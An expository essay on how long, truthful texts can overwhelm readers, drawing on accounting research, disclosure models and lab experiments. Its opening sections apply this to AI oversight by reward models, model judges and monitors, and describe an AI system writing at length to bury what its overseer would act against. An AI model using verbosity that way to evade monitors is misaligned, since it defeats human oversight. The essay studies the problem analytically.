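# Verbosity as a way to overwhelm overseers: evidence from company filings, lawsuits and AI systems

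## Why long texts are hard to oversee

Much supervision is done by reading. Shareholders judge a company largely from its annual report, a litigant judges an opponent's conduct from the documents the opponent hands over, and the developers of an AI system judge it from its answers, plans and records. These readers are overseers, meaning people or programs that check another party's work or reports and can act on the result, for instance by selling shares or blocking an action. Laws often forbid the writer to lie but do much less to limit length, so a writer who must tell the truth can still put an unwelcome fact where nobody is likely to read it.

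How well verbosity overwhelms overseers depends on processing costs, which are the time, skill and money a reader needs to get the relevant facts out of a text. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors’ Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) divides these costs into awareness, acquisition and integration. An investor has to learn that a piece of information exists, perhaps by skimming a 10-K (the annual report that US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC) for one footnote. She then has to extract the figure in usable form and work out how it affects the firm's value. Better search tools make awareness and acquisition easier but do little for integration. Replacing the human reader with a program changes the limit on how much can be processed but doesn't remove it, because computers also have finite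 capacity.

Obfuscation means making true information harder to find or understand in order to weaken the reader's response to it. This intent is hard to establish because texts also grow long for other reasons.

### Where length comes from

Some texts are long because their subject is complicated. A company that writes off goodwill (the premium it paid for another business over the value of that business's identifiable assets) has bad news and a lot to explain, so bad news and long text will appear together even if managers are candid. Two accounting scholars disagreed about this in Marketplace's radio report *Straight talk equals good business* (2006). Feng Li, who had found that companies doing poorly write more opaquely, thought managers were trying to fool the stock market. Robert Bloomfield of Cornell replied that it "isn't easy to look good while you're reporting bad news", and compared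 the manager to a husband, who has more to explain when he gets home late than when he is on time.

Aghamolla and Smith's *Strategic complexity in disclosure* presents a model in which a complex report can either give more precise information or obscure it, and managers issue complex reports after both very good and very bad news. Bertomeu (2023), in *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity*, objected that the model implies a favourable market response to complexity, contrary to the evidence. Even so, complexity alone is poor evidence of concealment, because good news can also need explaining.

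Texts also grow long out of habit or because length is rewarded. *A Pragmatic Approach to More Efficient Corporate Disclosure* (Bloomfield, 2012) uses Apple's 2010 annual report as a typical case. The report runs to 118 pages, with hundreds of words warning that forward-looking statements are unreliable and hundreds more explaining that Apple makes computers and mobile devices. The paper also cites a survey of people who prepare such reports. Among those who had added a disclosure after a comment from SEC staff, 71 percent would rarely or never remove it, even if it later proved unimportant. Reports grow this way even when no one wants to hide anything. Language models can acquire a similar habit when their training rewards longer answers.

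The remaining source of length is the intent to conceal. Blankespoor and colleagues point out that intent can't be observed, so researchers usually test whether a manager's disclosure choices vary with the manager's incentives. They can apply the same test to an AI system without settling whether a program has intentions. It would suggest concealment if the system wrote more when its text contained something the overseer would act against, but kept its text short when the task was equally complicated and there was nothing to hide. The sources of length also mix, so a manager with something to hide may not need to add any pages if the document is already 118 pages long by custom.

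AI developers often use programs as overseers. A reward model, for example, is trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score higher, which builds any error in the scoring into its behaviour.

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Developers use one when a test has no answer key and human graders would be slow or expensive.

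An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running software. A monitor is a program, often a language model, that reads an agent's plans, reasoning or actions and flags problems. A flag may stop the action or bring in a person.

### A reviewer who can read 60 pages

Suppose a reviewer has time to read 60 pages, and one page of a report would change her decision. If the report is 40 pages long, she reads all of it and will find that page. If it is 600 pages long and she picks pages at random, her chance of finding it is 60/600, or one in ten, even though the longer report contains nothing false and omits nothing. She would have to read 300 pages to have a 50% chance.

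She is even more likely to miss a fact that can be understood only by reading two pages together, such as a loan on one and the condition for its repayment on another. The chance that both pages are among the 60 she reads is (60/600) × (59/599), or about one in a hundred, while in the 40-page report she is still certain to read both.

With an accurate one-page index that identifies the vital page, the reviewer needs to read only two of the 60 pages she has time for, however long the report is. But the writer usually compiles the index. If it lists 60 harmless pages as the important ones and she reads only those, she has no chance of finding the vital page, compared with one in ten without an index.

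A reader can protect herself a little against a misleading index by reading the ten pages it ranks highest and 50 drawn at random from the remaining 590. She is still certain to read the vital page if the index ranks it in the top ten. If the writer has kept it out of the top ten, her chance of reading it is 50/590, or about 8.5 percent. That is poor protection for a single report, but it may be enough over many reports by the same writer, provided the writer faces a heavy penalty when she catches a bad index.

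In 2012, Bloomfield proposed that firms keep their full company reports but place a short selection of real news above them. Firms would have to include anything sufficiently newsworthy, could not include so much that the selection stopped being useful, and could not include an item less newsworthy than one they left out. The last rule is especially important because each trivial item a firm includes makes it easier to hold the firm liable for leaving out an important one. Somebody would still have to judge what counts as news, and Bloomfield conceded that writing the guidance would be challenging.

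### The incomplete revelation hypothesis

In *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting*, Bloomfield (2002) proposed that the harder a statistic is to extract from public data, the less completely market prices reflect it. This would give managers a reason to bury a fact in the footnotes even if professional investors could find it. Under the usual form of the efficient markets hypothesis, they would have no such reason, because prices fully reflect all public information, including the footnotes.

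The reasoning behind this goes back to the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If the price immediately reflected a fact that was costly to find, nobody could profit from finding it, so nobody would look, and the price could not reflect it. Prices therefore have to leave some reward for the work. Suppose a fund could make $50,000 by trading on a buried liability. If finding it costs $5,000, several funds will do the work, and their trades will push most of the information into the price. If it costs $60,000, none will. The investors are acting sensibly in both cases, and Bloomfield stressed that a market can be inefficient without being irrational.

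Managers can make bad news harder to process. *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (Li, 2006) argues that managers who do so hope to keep the news out of the share price, or at least to delay its effect. Even a delay can be useful. Blankespoor and colleagues mention managers who want time to sell their own shares, or for good news to turn up and offset the bad.

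The gain from obfuscation is limited. Li doubted that a company could hide much about the year just ended, since the report contains detailed figures on it. He thought managers had more to gain by obscuring the future, for example the fact that this year's good profits will not last. Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp, in a study that the American Accounting Association (2017) publicised, concluded that investors faced with hard-to-read reports rely more on outside sources, which at least partly cancels the benefit of obfuscation. The hypothesis also applies to information that is hard to understand for any reason, and a complicated merger is hard to understand even when the managers explain it as well as anyone could. The hypothesis therefore identifies a motive for obfuscation, but showing that a given manager acted on it takes other evidence.

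### Persson's overloaded buyer

A share price reflects the work of many readers. *Attention manipulation and information overload* (Persson, 2018) instead models a single reader, a buyer dealing with a seller who must by law disclose information. All communication in the model is truthful.

The most important factor is what the buyer would do if she learned nothing. In an illustrative case, a product brings her a gain of $10 with probability 0.8 and a loss of $30 otherwise. Her expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2, so she buys by default. In general, she buys by default when the probability of a good outcome exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which here is 30/40, or 0.75. More information can then change her decision only by stopping the purchase, so the seller would rather she had none.

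Now the law requires the seller to alert the buyer to the one topic that affects her payoff. The seller moves first and sends "cues", brief notices that a topic exists. One cue must be about the relevant topic, but the seller can add as many about irrelevant topics as it is willing to pay for. The buyer can't tell which cue is relevant until she opens it, and opening each one takes effort. She can study at most two topics in depth before deciding whether to buy.

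If the seller sends only the required cue, the buyer studies that topic, which we assume tells her whether the product is good. She then buys only if it is, and her expected gain rises to $8, so the information is worth $6 to her. If opening each cue costs 20 cents, finding the relevant one among ten costs about a dollar on average, so she does it. With 100 cues, it costs about $10, which is more than the information is worth, so she picks two topics at random instead. Her chance of picking the right one is 2 percent, and her expected gain falls to $2.12, compared with $2 without any disclosure law.

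Persson proved more generally that as the cost of sending a cue approaches zero, the seller sends more and more irrelevant cues and the buyer's expected welfare falls. The same result holds for any fixed limit on topics, not just two, if there are enough irrelevant topics to send.

One remedy is to regulate the format of disclosures as well as their content, for example by requiring a standard table or a one-page summary. Persson's model favours such rules over a bare duty to disclose, but in the model sellers can get around them by complicating the product itself. A landlord can replace one monthly rent with separate, clearly stated charges for maintenance, utilities, parking, laundry and moving in. The total is the same, but a tenant who can examine only two charges learns very little about it. As splitting becomes easier, the charges become so numerous and so small that nothing she can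 learn from two of them changes her decision. Persson concluded that where sellers respond in this way, regulators may have to restrict the design of the product.

Persson cited bank accounts as a real case of overload. The Pew Health Group found that the disclosure statements for checking accounts at the ten largest US banks had a median length of 111 pages, and that no bank put the key information about fees on a single page. That fits Persson's model of deliberate overload, though cautious lawyers could also have produced statements that long. Her paper also has a version in which overload arises without anyone trying to hide anything. Many sellers compete for one buyer's attention, and when contacting the buyer becomes easy, so many poor offers arrive that the buyer gives up sorting them from the good ones.

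Persson's model leaves out one defence, which is that a wary reader could treat excess length as a warning. The seller in the model does not know whether close study would turn up good or bad news, so the buyer can infer nothing about the product from the amount of detail. But a manager who has just closed a terrible year does know, and if readers grew suspicious of long reports, using length to hide the bad news would defeat its purpose. Experiments such as the one in *Complex Disclosure* (2021) can test whether people actually read that way.

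### Four conditions to look for

Length is a plausible means of concealment when four conditions hold together. One is that the writer's interests conflict with the reader's. Such a conflict does not always favor length, because the reader's default matters too. In Persson's model, a seller whose buyer refuses by default cuts the product down to two components or fewer and works hard to explain them. By the same logic, a writer has a reason to bury faults if the reviewer approves everything in which she finds no fault, but a reason to be clear if she approves only what she has understood.

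For length to count as evidence against a writer, the writer must also have controlled it. In the survey that Bloomfield cited, 70 percent of preparers agreed that they had little or no discretion to reduce disclosures, so a long report is weak evidence against any one of them. Preparers who cannot cut disclosures may still be free to add more.

A long text is hard to oversee only when the reader has too little capacity to review it, so the deadline matters as much as the page count. A reviewer with a month and a staff can handle six hundred pages.

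Finally, overwhelming readers works only if the penalty for excess is weak. Bloomfield wrote in 2012 that he knew of no SEC action or investor lawsuit arising from excessive disclosure, whereas many arise from too little. In Persson's terms, the writer can then add irrelevant cues with almost no penalty. If each needless page carried a penalty, the writer would add fewer cues, and at some point the buyer would find it worthwhile to sort through them again.

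## A laboratory game in which truthful reports can be made hard to read

Company reports are poorly suited to testing whether readers treat length as a warning, because a report may be long for innocent reasons. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin therefore built a game that rules out such reasons and described it in *Complex Disclosure*.

At a Harvard Business School laboratory, 294 people aged 25 or younger played the game in sessions of 30 rounds. In every round, the computer paired the players at random, made one the sender and the other the receiver, and showed the sender a secret whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The sender could not lie about the number or withhold it. He chose only how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20, and the computer filled it with random whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number.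 A secret 4 could appear as a single 4 or as a table of 20 numbers. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. If she ran out of time, the computer guessed at random for her.

The receiver earned 110 units for an exact guess, 102 if she was off by one, and less for each further step, down to −54 if she was off by nine. The sender's pay depended only on the receiver's guess, rising from −54 for a guess of 1 to 110 for a guess of 10. So the sender wanted a high guess and the receiver wanted an accurate one, and both learned this from the instructions. Each player received a dollar for every 150 units, plus $5 for turning up.

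### Why only the worst sender should hide

Economists including Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the "unravelling" argument around 1980 about sellers who can choose not to disclose the quality of their goods. It applies equally to senders who can make their reports hard to read.

Suppose every sender used twenty numbers and receivers could not interpret them. A receiver would then guess near the average of the secret numbers, 5.5. Senders holding 6 or more would do better to report plainly, and only those holding 1 to 5 would still send long reports. Once receivers noticed, they would respond to a long report by guessing about 3, the average of those five numbers. Senders holding 4 or 5 would then gain by reporting plainly, which leaves 1, 2 and 3. The average of these is 2, so the sender holding 3 would switch to a plain report too, followed by the sender holding 2. Only the sender holding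 1 has nothing to gain from clarity, so a receiver who has followed the argument guesses 1 whenever she sees a long report.

The argument holds only if the receiver understands why senders choose long reports and lets that knowledge override a sum she has just done in a hurry.

### What the players did

Senders used five numbers or fewer in only 43 percent of rounds, and fifteen or more in 38 percent. How many they used depended heavily on what they had to report.

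| Secret number | Reports of 15 to 20 numbers | Reports of 1 to 5 numbers | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 20% | 58% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | 9.6 |

Senders with good numbers behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but the unravelling stopped partway down the scale. Senders with middling numbers still commonly sent long reports, although they should have wanted to set themselves apart from those with the worst numbers.

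The median guess was correct for every secret number, so the senders' profit came from the minority of guesses that were wrong. When a report had the full twenty numbers, the secret number averaged 3.5 and the guess averaged 4.1. Part of that gap arose because receivers ran out of time on almost 10 percent of these reports and the computer guessed for them. Without those rounds, the average gap falls from 0.66 to 0.48.

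Even so, senders gained by hiding low numbers. A sender holding a 2 could expect to earn about 18 units (12 cents) more per round than if play had fully unravelled. Senders holding a 1 would have earned even more if they had all used long reports, but about one in seven gave a short one. Some may have done so on principle. When they were receivers, players who reported low numbers plainly also tended to guess one too high on plain reports, as if to reward the sender's candour.

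### One round, three receivers

A simplified round shows how a receiver can go wrong. Suppose the secret number can only be 2 or 7, and it is 2. In the experiment, 72 percent of senders with a 2 sent a long report, compared with 20 percent of those with a 7. This sender's long report contains twenty numbers, and the receiver, adding them in a hurry, gets 7. Assume she gets such sums right 70 percent of the time and otherwise always gets the other number.

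A wary receiver compares two explanations. The number may be 7 and her sum correct, which has a weight of 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, or the number may be 2 and her sum wrong, which has a weight of 0.72 × 0.30 = 0.216. The chance that the number is 7 is therefore 0.14/0.356, or 39 percent, and her best guess under the game's pay scheme is 3.

A naive receiver doesn't connect length with bad news. She thinks either sender is equally likely to send a long report, so she puts the chance of a 7 at 70 percent, the chance that she added correctly. An overconfident receiver knows how senders behave but believes that she gets 95 percent of sums right. Her weights are 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 and 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.036, so she thinks a 7 is 84 percent likely.

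| Receiver | Chance she gives to 7 | Best guess | Sender earns | Receiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a plain 2 | 0% | 2 | −29 | 110 |
| Wary | 39% | 3 | −6 | 102 |
| Naive | 70% | 6 | 57 | 57 |
| Overconfident | 84% | 7 | 75 | 38 |

With these numbers, the overconfident receiver does worst, even though she fully understands the sender's motive. Her mistake earns the sender an extra 104 units, or about 69 cents.

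### Naivety or overconfidence

Jin, Luca and Martin questioned the players after the last round to find out how common each error was. They asked for the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers, and counted players as naive if their answer was above the true average. Of the 294 players, 12.6 percent were naive by this measure. The researchers also gave 160 of the players four sums of twenty numbers each and asked them how many they had got right. Of these players, 33.8 percent overestimated their score.

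The players as a group believed, if anything, too strongly that long reports were bad news. They estimated the average secret number behind the longest reports at 2.5, when it was really 3.6. Yet they failed to act on this belief during the game, when their guesses on such reports averaged 4.2.

Since both errors push guesses upward, the economists built a model of a receiver to tell the two apart. The simulated receiver starts with a belief about which numbers lie behind long reports, adds up the numbers in the report, possibly making a mistake, combines the sum with the belief as in the round above, and makes the guess with the highest expected pay. The economists took the frequency and size of the receiver's adding errors from the arithmetic test, and a 7 percent rate of random guessing from the rounds with short reports. They did not fit either figure to the guesses the model was meant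 to explain.

In the first version she makes adding errors but holds no false beliefs about the senders or herself. On secret numbers from 1 to 3 she guesses 0.71 too high, close to the real players' 0.77. This is largely because nobody can guess lower than 1, so any error about a 1 goes upward. Adding errors alone can therefore explain much of the senders' profit on the lowest numbers.

This version does not match real players on higher numbers, because its simulated receivers discount high sums more than people do. On numbers from 4 to 7 they guess 0.18 too low, whereas real players guessed 0.10 too high. On numbers from 8 to 10 they guess 1.66 too low, compared with 0.89 too low for real players. Making 12.6 percent of the simulated receivers naive barely helps. Giving them the overconfidence measured in the arithmetic test instead changes the errors in the two ranges to 0.02 too high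 and 0.90 too low, and adding naivety as well does not improve the overall fit. The simulations therefore point to overconfidence as the main cause.

That conclusion is less secure than the fact that hiding paid. Players were not rewarded for answering the questions about beliefs accurately, and the model describes one representative receiver instead of 294 different ones. A further test gave 70 players more sums and told them how often each answer would occur. These frequencies were the ones behind long reports in their own session. The players still guessed too high, by 0.95 when the answer was 1, compared with 1.33 in the game, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. The result is consistent with overconfidence, but also with people forgetting the odds as soon as they have a sum in front of them. A version of the model that allowed for such forgetting fitted about as well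 overall but predicted the direction of the mistakes less accurately.

### Why feedback did not end the practice

After every round both players learned the secret number, the length of the report, the guess and their own pay. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, senders could stay silent but could not be obscure, and repeated feedback of this kind moved play towards unravelling. Here receivers improved a little, and their average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten.

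Senders were learning too. Those holding a 10 cut their reports from an average of 5.8 numbers to 2.5, while those holding a 1 lengthened theirs from 14.5 to 16.0. In separate sessions without feedback, receivers' errors were about as large as they were with feedback, and senders with the lowest numbers used long reports somewhat less often. Feedback seems to have helped senders learn when to hide their numbers more than it helped receivers learn to be wary.

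Overconfidence is a possible reason. Other experiments have found that people give more weight to good news about their own ability than to bad news. A receiver who learns that she was wrong can blame one careless mistake and keep trusting her next sum.

### From sums to texts

The adding task favours the sender more than a written report would, because the receiver has to add every number in the table, while someone reading a long report can skip or search for the page that matters. A calculator would have removed the difficulty altogether. Jin, Luca and Martin suggest a follow-up in which receivers may buy one, and expect overconfident players to undervalue it. An overseer who overestimates her own reading ability might likewise refuse help.

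There is some evidence that people overrate their understanding of prose. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) describes experiments in which almost 6,700 people rated scientific explanations. Some explanations were circular, such as one that attributed the light from crushed candy to invented things called "plotens". Jargon hid this flaw until participants had to answer questions or explain the matter themselves, and then they realised they had not understood. The texts were short and nobody was trying to win money from the readers, so the experiments are relevant to overconfidence but not to the strategic use of length.

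Readers of company prose may also be warier than the receivers were. In the study of investors that the American Accounting Association publicised, hard-to-read explanations of poor results led to more negative judgments, probably because readers discounted the managers' assurances about the future. *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures* (Asay, Libby and Rennekamp, 2018) tested how experienced managers word good and bad news. The bad news was less readable only among managers with a stronger motive to look good, mainly because they took more trouble to write good news clearly. Bad reports can therefore be harder to read than good ones even when no one set out to obscure them.

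However, naivety may well be more common outside the laboratory than the experiment's figure of 12.6 percent. The conflict of interest was announced, so every player knew that the sender wanted a high guess, and had usually been a sender too. Readers who think a writer is neutral have less reason to be suspicious.

The sender in the game also knew the truth exactly, whereas a writer who has not noticed a fault in his own work cannot choose length to hide it. Length in the game gave the receiver no useful information. Where detail can inform, as in the model in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, the unravelling argument is much weaker, because good senders also have reasons to write at length.

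### Later experiments

Other laboratory experiments also find that people use complexity when it benefits them, but differ on whether the practice lasts. *Complex Disclosure* summarises an experiment by De Clippel and Rozen (2020) in which senders could make receivers count blue and red balls in a display. Most senders used this option strategically. The sender's chosen strategy took effect only some of the time, so receivers were unsure what a difficult display meant. Obfuscation could therefore survive in this game even if every receiver reasoned correctly.

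Buyers in a market have another defence, since they can go to a competing seller. Beckett (2024), in *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*, tested this for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Two sellers offered identical goods to two buyers, and in some markets could split the price into as many as 16 parts that the buyers had to add up. Average prices paid were more than 70 percent higher than in markets that allowed only a single price, and buyers' mistakes rose by 16 percentage points from a base of about 1 percent. In a second experiment, going from two sellers to four cut the price increase due to complexity from 69 to 38 percent. But buyers had more offers to work through, and they made mistakes 20 percent of the time instead of 10.

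Fehr and Wu (2025), in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, found that buyers' wariness does protect them in some markets when complexity adds no value. Six sellers competed over 20 periods and could add extra features to a basic product. Buyers had to spend time examining each feature's value and price. In one treatment, the extras added no value overall and only split up the price. Complex products were then usually worse, and buyers noticed and avoided them. In half of the markets, complexity declined until buyers received almost all the gains from trade, while in the other half complexity stayed high.

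Complexity persisted when the extra features were worth more than they cost to make. Products with more features were then typically better, so buyers had little reason to avoid them, and sellers kept about a third of the gains. Sellers also tended to list the worst features last, where buyers were least likely to look.

The receivers in the number game faced useless complexity too, and it persisted through 30 rounds. One likely reason is that they had to guess a number from whatever the sender gave them, while a buyer who distrusts a complicated offer can leave it unread and take a simpler one.

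## US annual reports after bad years

Investors who distrust a long annual report can sell their shares, but they need a reason to link length with bad news. Li looked for this link in 55,719 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2004. He compared each report's length and reading difficulty with the company's operating profit that year and its profits in later years.

A program first removed headings, tables and financial statements and counted the words that were left. To score difficulty, Li used the Fog index, a formula that Robert Gunning published in 1952:

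Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

A complex word is one with three or more syllables. A report whose sentences average 24.5 words, and in which 24 percent of the words are complex, has a score of 0.4 × (24.5 + 24) = 19.4, the average in the sample. In theory, the score is the number of years of schooling a reader needs to understand the text on first reading. By the usual interpretation, 12 to 14 is ideal and 18 or more is unreadable. Wall Street Journal editorials averaged 15.2.

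### Losses and short-lived profits

Companies that had lost money filed reports that were longer and harder to read, even after Li controlled for size, age, industry, mergers and business volatility. The differences look modest compared with the ordinary variation among reports.

| | Fog index | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of all reports | 18.4 to 20.2 | 15,200 to 37,000 |
| Company with a loss instead of a profit | 0.16 higher | about 20% more |
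| Profit of 11% of assets instead of zero | 0.05 lower | about 5% fewer |

Li called the link with current earnings small. Adding 0.4 words to the average sentence would raise the Fog index as much as a loss does, and knowing a company's earnings hardly helped him predict its score. The 20 percent difference in length is more substantial. For a report of median length, it comes to about 4,700 words, or nearly 20 minutes of reading. But length varies so much for other reasons that an investor could not identify loss-making companies by page count.

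Poor earnings were associated with harder sentences, as measured by the Fog index, mainly in management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), where managers explain the results and the outlook. The association with longer text was stronger in the notes to the financial statements. Li suggested that managers might use long notes to deter investors, though a company in trouble may also have more to report there, such as write-downs and renegotiated loans.

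He also found that among profitable companies, those with harder-to-read reports had less persistent profits, meaning that less of one year's profit carried over into the next. If one company's report had a Fog index of 18.4 and another's had 20.2, the second company would keep about 5 cents less of each extra dollar of this year's profit next year, and 7 cents less the year after. Going from 15,200 words to 37,000 made about as much difference to the following year's profit as this increase in Fog. So did a comparable increase in accruals, the part of profit that does not correspond to cash received, which accounting researchers already knew could signal that profits may not last.

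This fits Li's expectation that managers would mainly obscure information about the future. The pattern was also stronger at companies with more unexercised stock options, where managers had more reason to keep the share price up, although the evidence was weaker for report length than for the Fog index. But managers should be just as keen to hide that a loss will last, and Li found little sign that companies with lasting losses wrote longer or harder-to-read reports than companies with temporary ones.

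He also found no evidence that the reports had fooled the stock market. Neither length nor Fog predicted share returns over the four years after filing, which left him puzzled about what managers gained. In the University of Michigan's *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, he said that unreadable reports might not hurt small investors, because share prices already seemed to reflect the warning.

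### Does bad news simply take more words?

*Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"* (Bloomfield, 2008) examined several explanations for these results and went through one company's reports over three years to see what might explain their length. As Goncalves, Gaio and Ramos (2022) summarise Bloomfield's argument, managers may be obscuring poor results, or bad news may just be harder to communicate. Accounting researchers call the second explanation "ontological" because it attributes the difficulty to the nature of the news.

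Short-lived profits, like losses, could take more space to explain honestly. For example, a company that made most of its profit by selling its headquarters needs space to describe the sale and explain that the profit will not recur.

Li partly answered this by repeating the test on companies that reported no special items, which are unusual gains or losses such as those from selling a headquarters. The results were similar. However, a business can be complicated without special items, and in Li's data, companies with mergers or volatile earnings had longer and harder-to-read reports regardless of the year's profit.

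A better test needs companies whose reported news is good but whose managers still have something to hide. *Earnings management and annual report readability* (Lo, Ramos and Rogo, 2017) studied such companies, which had probably managed their earnings to beat the previous year's. Earnings management means using accounting choices, or the timing of sales and spending, to reach a profit target. For example, if a company earned $100 million last year and is on course for $98 million this year, its managers might postpone some maintenance, bring forward a few sales and report $101 million.

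Lo and colleagues found that the companies most likely to have managed their earnings to beat the previous year's profit had more complex management discussion and analysis sections (MD&As), although readability generally improves with earnings. If good news were simply easier to write up, these companies' MD&As should have been easier to read than those of companies whose profit fell. The researchers concluded that obfuscation contributes to complexity.

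The result is strong evidence against the ontological explanation if "news" means the reported profit. It is weaker evidence if "news" means the true state of the business, because the imaginary company did have a worse year, and explaining its delayed maintenance and early sales honestly would also take some complicated sentences. Researchers usually have to infer earnings management from the accounts, so some of the suspected companies may not have managed their earnings. Since Lo and colleagues measured complexity with the Fog index, their result is better evidence about difficult prose than about length.

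*The Fog index in accounting research* (Efretuei and Hussainey, 2023) reviewed 126 articles and found that the main difficulty in using the index was still separating obfuscation from the complexity of a company's circumstances. Some of the articles found obfuscation, while others found that managers had adjusted their disclosures to inform readers. Later work on earnings calls tries to separate the two.

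### Trouble with the Fog index

The index may not measure difficulty well. *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) pointed out that the long words in annual reports are mostly ordinary business words such as "company", "operations" and "management", which don't confuse their readers. It also found that sentence length, the other half of the formula, is hard to measure accurately in financial documents.

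The Fog index can rate a hard sentence as easier to read than a simple one, as two invented examples show. No shareholder would need help with "Management expects the company's operations to grow", but three of its seven words are complex, so its Fog index is 0.4 × (7 + 42.9) = 19.9, which is worse than the average annual report's. Many shareholders would need help with "The firm wrote puts on its own stock", which means that the company has sold others the right to make it buy back its shares at a fixed price, perhaps at a ruinous time. That sentence scores only 3.2 because it has eight words of one syllable each.

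The Fog index is also a poor guide to verbosity, because managers can be wordy in short sentences. In Li's sample, longer reports tended to have a higher score, but longer MD&As tended to have a slightly lower one.

Loughran and McDonald proposed measuring the size of the file that a company submits to the SEC. After companies submitted larger files, their share prices were more volatile, their earnings departed further from expectations, and analysts' forecasts disagreed more. These differences remained after Loughran and McDonald controlled for other variables, and they did not think the companies' complexity could explain the results. File size therefore seems to partly reflect how hard it is for outsiders to judge a company.

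File size doesn't explain why a filing is large. The file contains prose, exhibits, graphics and spreadsheets, and a company with many subsidiaries will have more of all of these. In a later review, *Textual Analysis in Finance*, Loughran and McDonald (2021) argued that it is unclear what readability research measures, and that the field would do better to measure complexity. That may be a more accurate name, but it doesn't reveal a company's motive either.

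Siano and Wysocki (2019) raised a different objection in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*. Researchers who score the readability of reports usually delete or ignore the figures, yet sentences with figures tend to use plainer words. In 1,095 Wall Street Journal articles that were not about company earnings, sentences without figures scored almost four Fog points higher than sentences with them. Journalists writing about trade or monetary policy had no bad results of their own to hide, so the connection probably comes from how people write about quantities.

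Siano and Wysocki repeated Li's test on the MD&As in 63,119 annual reports from 1994 to 2017. At first they found the same pattern, with less profitable companies scoring higher on the Fog index. When they controlled for how many numbers each MD&A contained relative to its length, the link became much weaker, and in some versions of the test was no longer statistically significant. A newer readability score, the Bog index, gave similar results, as did quarterly reports from 1987 to 1993.

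Much of what looked like foggy writing after bad years may be a shortage of figures. The shortage could be innocent, since managers have more figures they are glad to quote after a good year. But managers can also leave out figures to conceal bad results. Suppose one manager writes that sales "fell 14 percent", while another hides the fall by writing that sales "reflected challenging conditions in several of our principal markets". The second text has fewer figures and more long words, both because of the concealment. A test that compares only texts with equally many figures would therefore exclude part of the concealment it was meant to detect. Siano and Wysocki accepted that managers' unobserved aims might explain both features.

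Their objection applies to readability scores. They did not test whether loss-making companies write longer reports, so the objection does not affect Li's 20 percent figure. Those companies may still have written more simply because they had more to explain.

### Comparing each report with the last one

In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen studied how much companies changed their reports from year to year. Measuring each company against its own earlier reports largely avoids comparing different kinds of business, such as a bank and a shoe shop. An investor learns nothing new from the length of a report that is always long, but might learn something from a passage that was not there the year before.

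The researchers collected annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 and compared each with the report for the same period a year earlier. One of their four measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. They illustrated it with three short sentences:

- "We expect demand to increase."
- "We expect worldwide demand to increase."
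- "We expect weakness in sales."

The first two share five of six different words, so their similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. The first and third share only two of eight, or 0.25. Because this measure ignores how often a word occurs, it can miss an important change made with words that appear elsewhere in the report. Another measure therefore compares the texts side by side, as a word processor does when it tracks changes, and counts the words the company added, deleted or altered.

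Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the group with the smallest changes and selling short shares in the group with the largest, holding each position for three months. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. With larger companies given more weight, the strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percent a month after adjustment for standard risk factors, or up to about 7 percent a year.

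Changes to the risk factors section, where companies list what could go wrong, were more informative. A strategy based on that section alone earned up to 1.88 percentage points a month, or more than 22 percent a year. The paper's abstract gives this figure, but it is the highest from several versions of the test. Cohen and colleagues called the results for individual sections suggestive because they varied.

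The researchers classified 86 percent of the changes as negative based on their wording, and the remaining 14 percent predicted higher returns. The threat of lawsuits may explain much of this imbalance. Investors can sue a company for omitting foreseeable problems, which gives companies a strong reason to include even the tiniest details, according to a Harvard Magazine (2019) article on the study. The threat therefore leads companies to write long reports and to include warnings in them.

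### Why nobody noticed

Investors could miss changes like those in the annual reports of Baxter International, a maker of medical products. In its report for 2008, Baxter warned that it might face additional charges related to its Colleague infusion pump, a device for delivering food and drugs. In the next report, filed in February 2010, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", mentioned the pump almost three times as often, and added a passage about closer scrutiny by regulators.

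The share price did not move when Baxter filed the report, or for two months afterwards. Then the New York Times reported that regulators were tightening their rules for infusion pumps. Ten days later, it reported that Baxter was recalling its Colleague pump. The shares fell more than 20 percent in the two weeks around these articles.

Cohen and colleagues found a similar delay across the market. On average, share prices did not react in the days around a heavily revised report. They fell behind gradually over the next six months and did not recover, as one would expect if investors learned the news later from other sources. Heavily revised reports also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies.

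The annual reports in the study averaged 44,430 words, so 20 altered words would make up less than 0.05% of the text. A person reading 250 words a minute would need almost six hours to read this year's report and last year's, and would have to remember the old wording well enough to spot the difference. A word processor can compare the two in moments. The main obstacle is therefore that an investor who doesn't know a passage has changed has little reason to look for the change.

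Financial tables are easier to compare across years because they usually print last year's figures beside this year's. The text rarely includes such a comparison, though managers used phrases such as "compared to last year" in about a third of the reports. Cohen and colleagues found that their strategy's profits came mainly from the other two-thirds, where readers had to make the comparison themselves.

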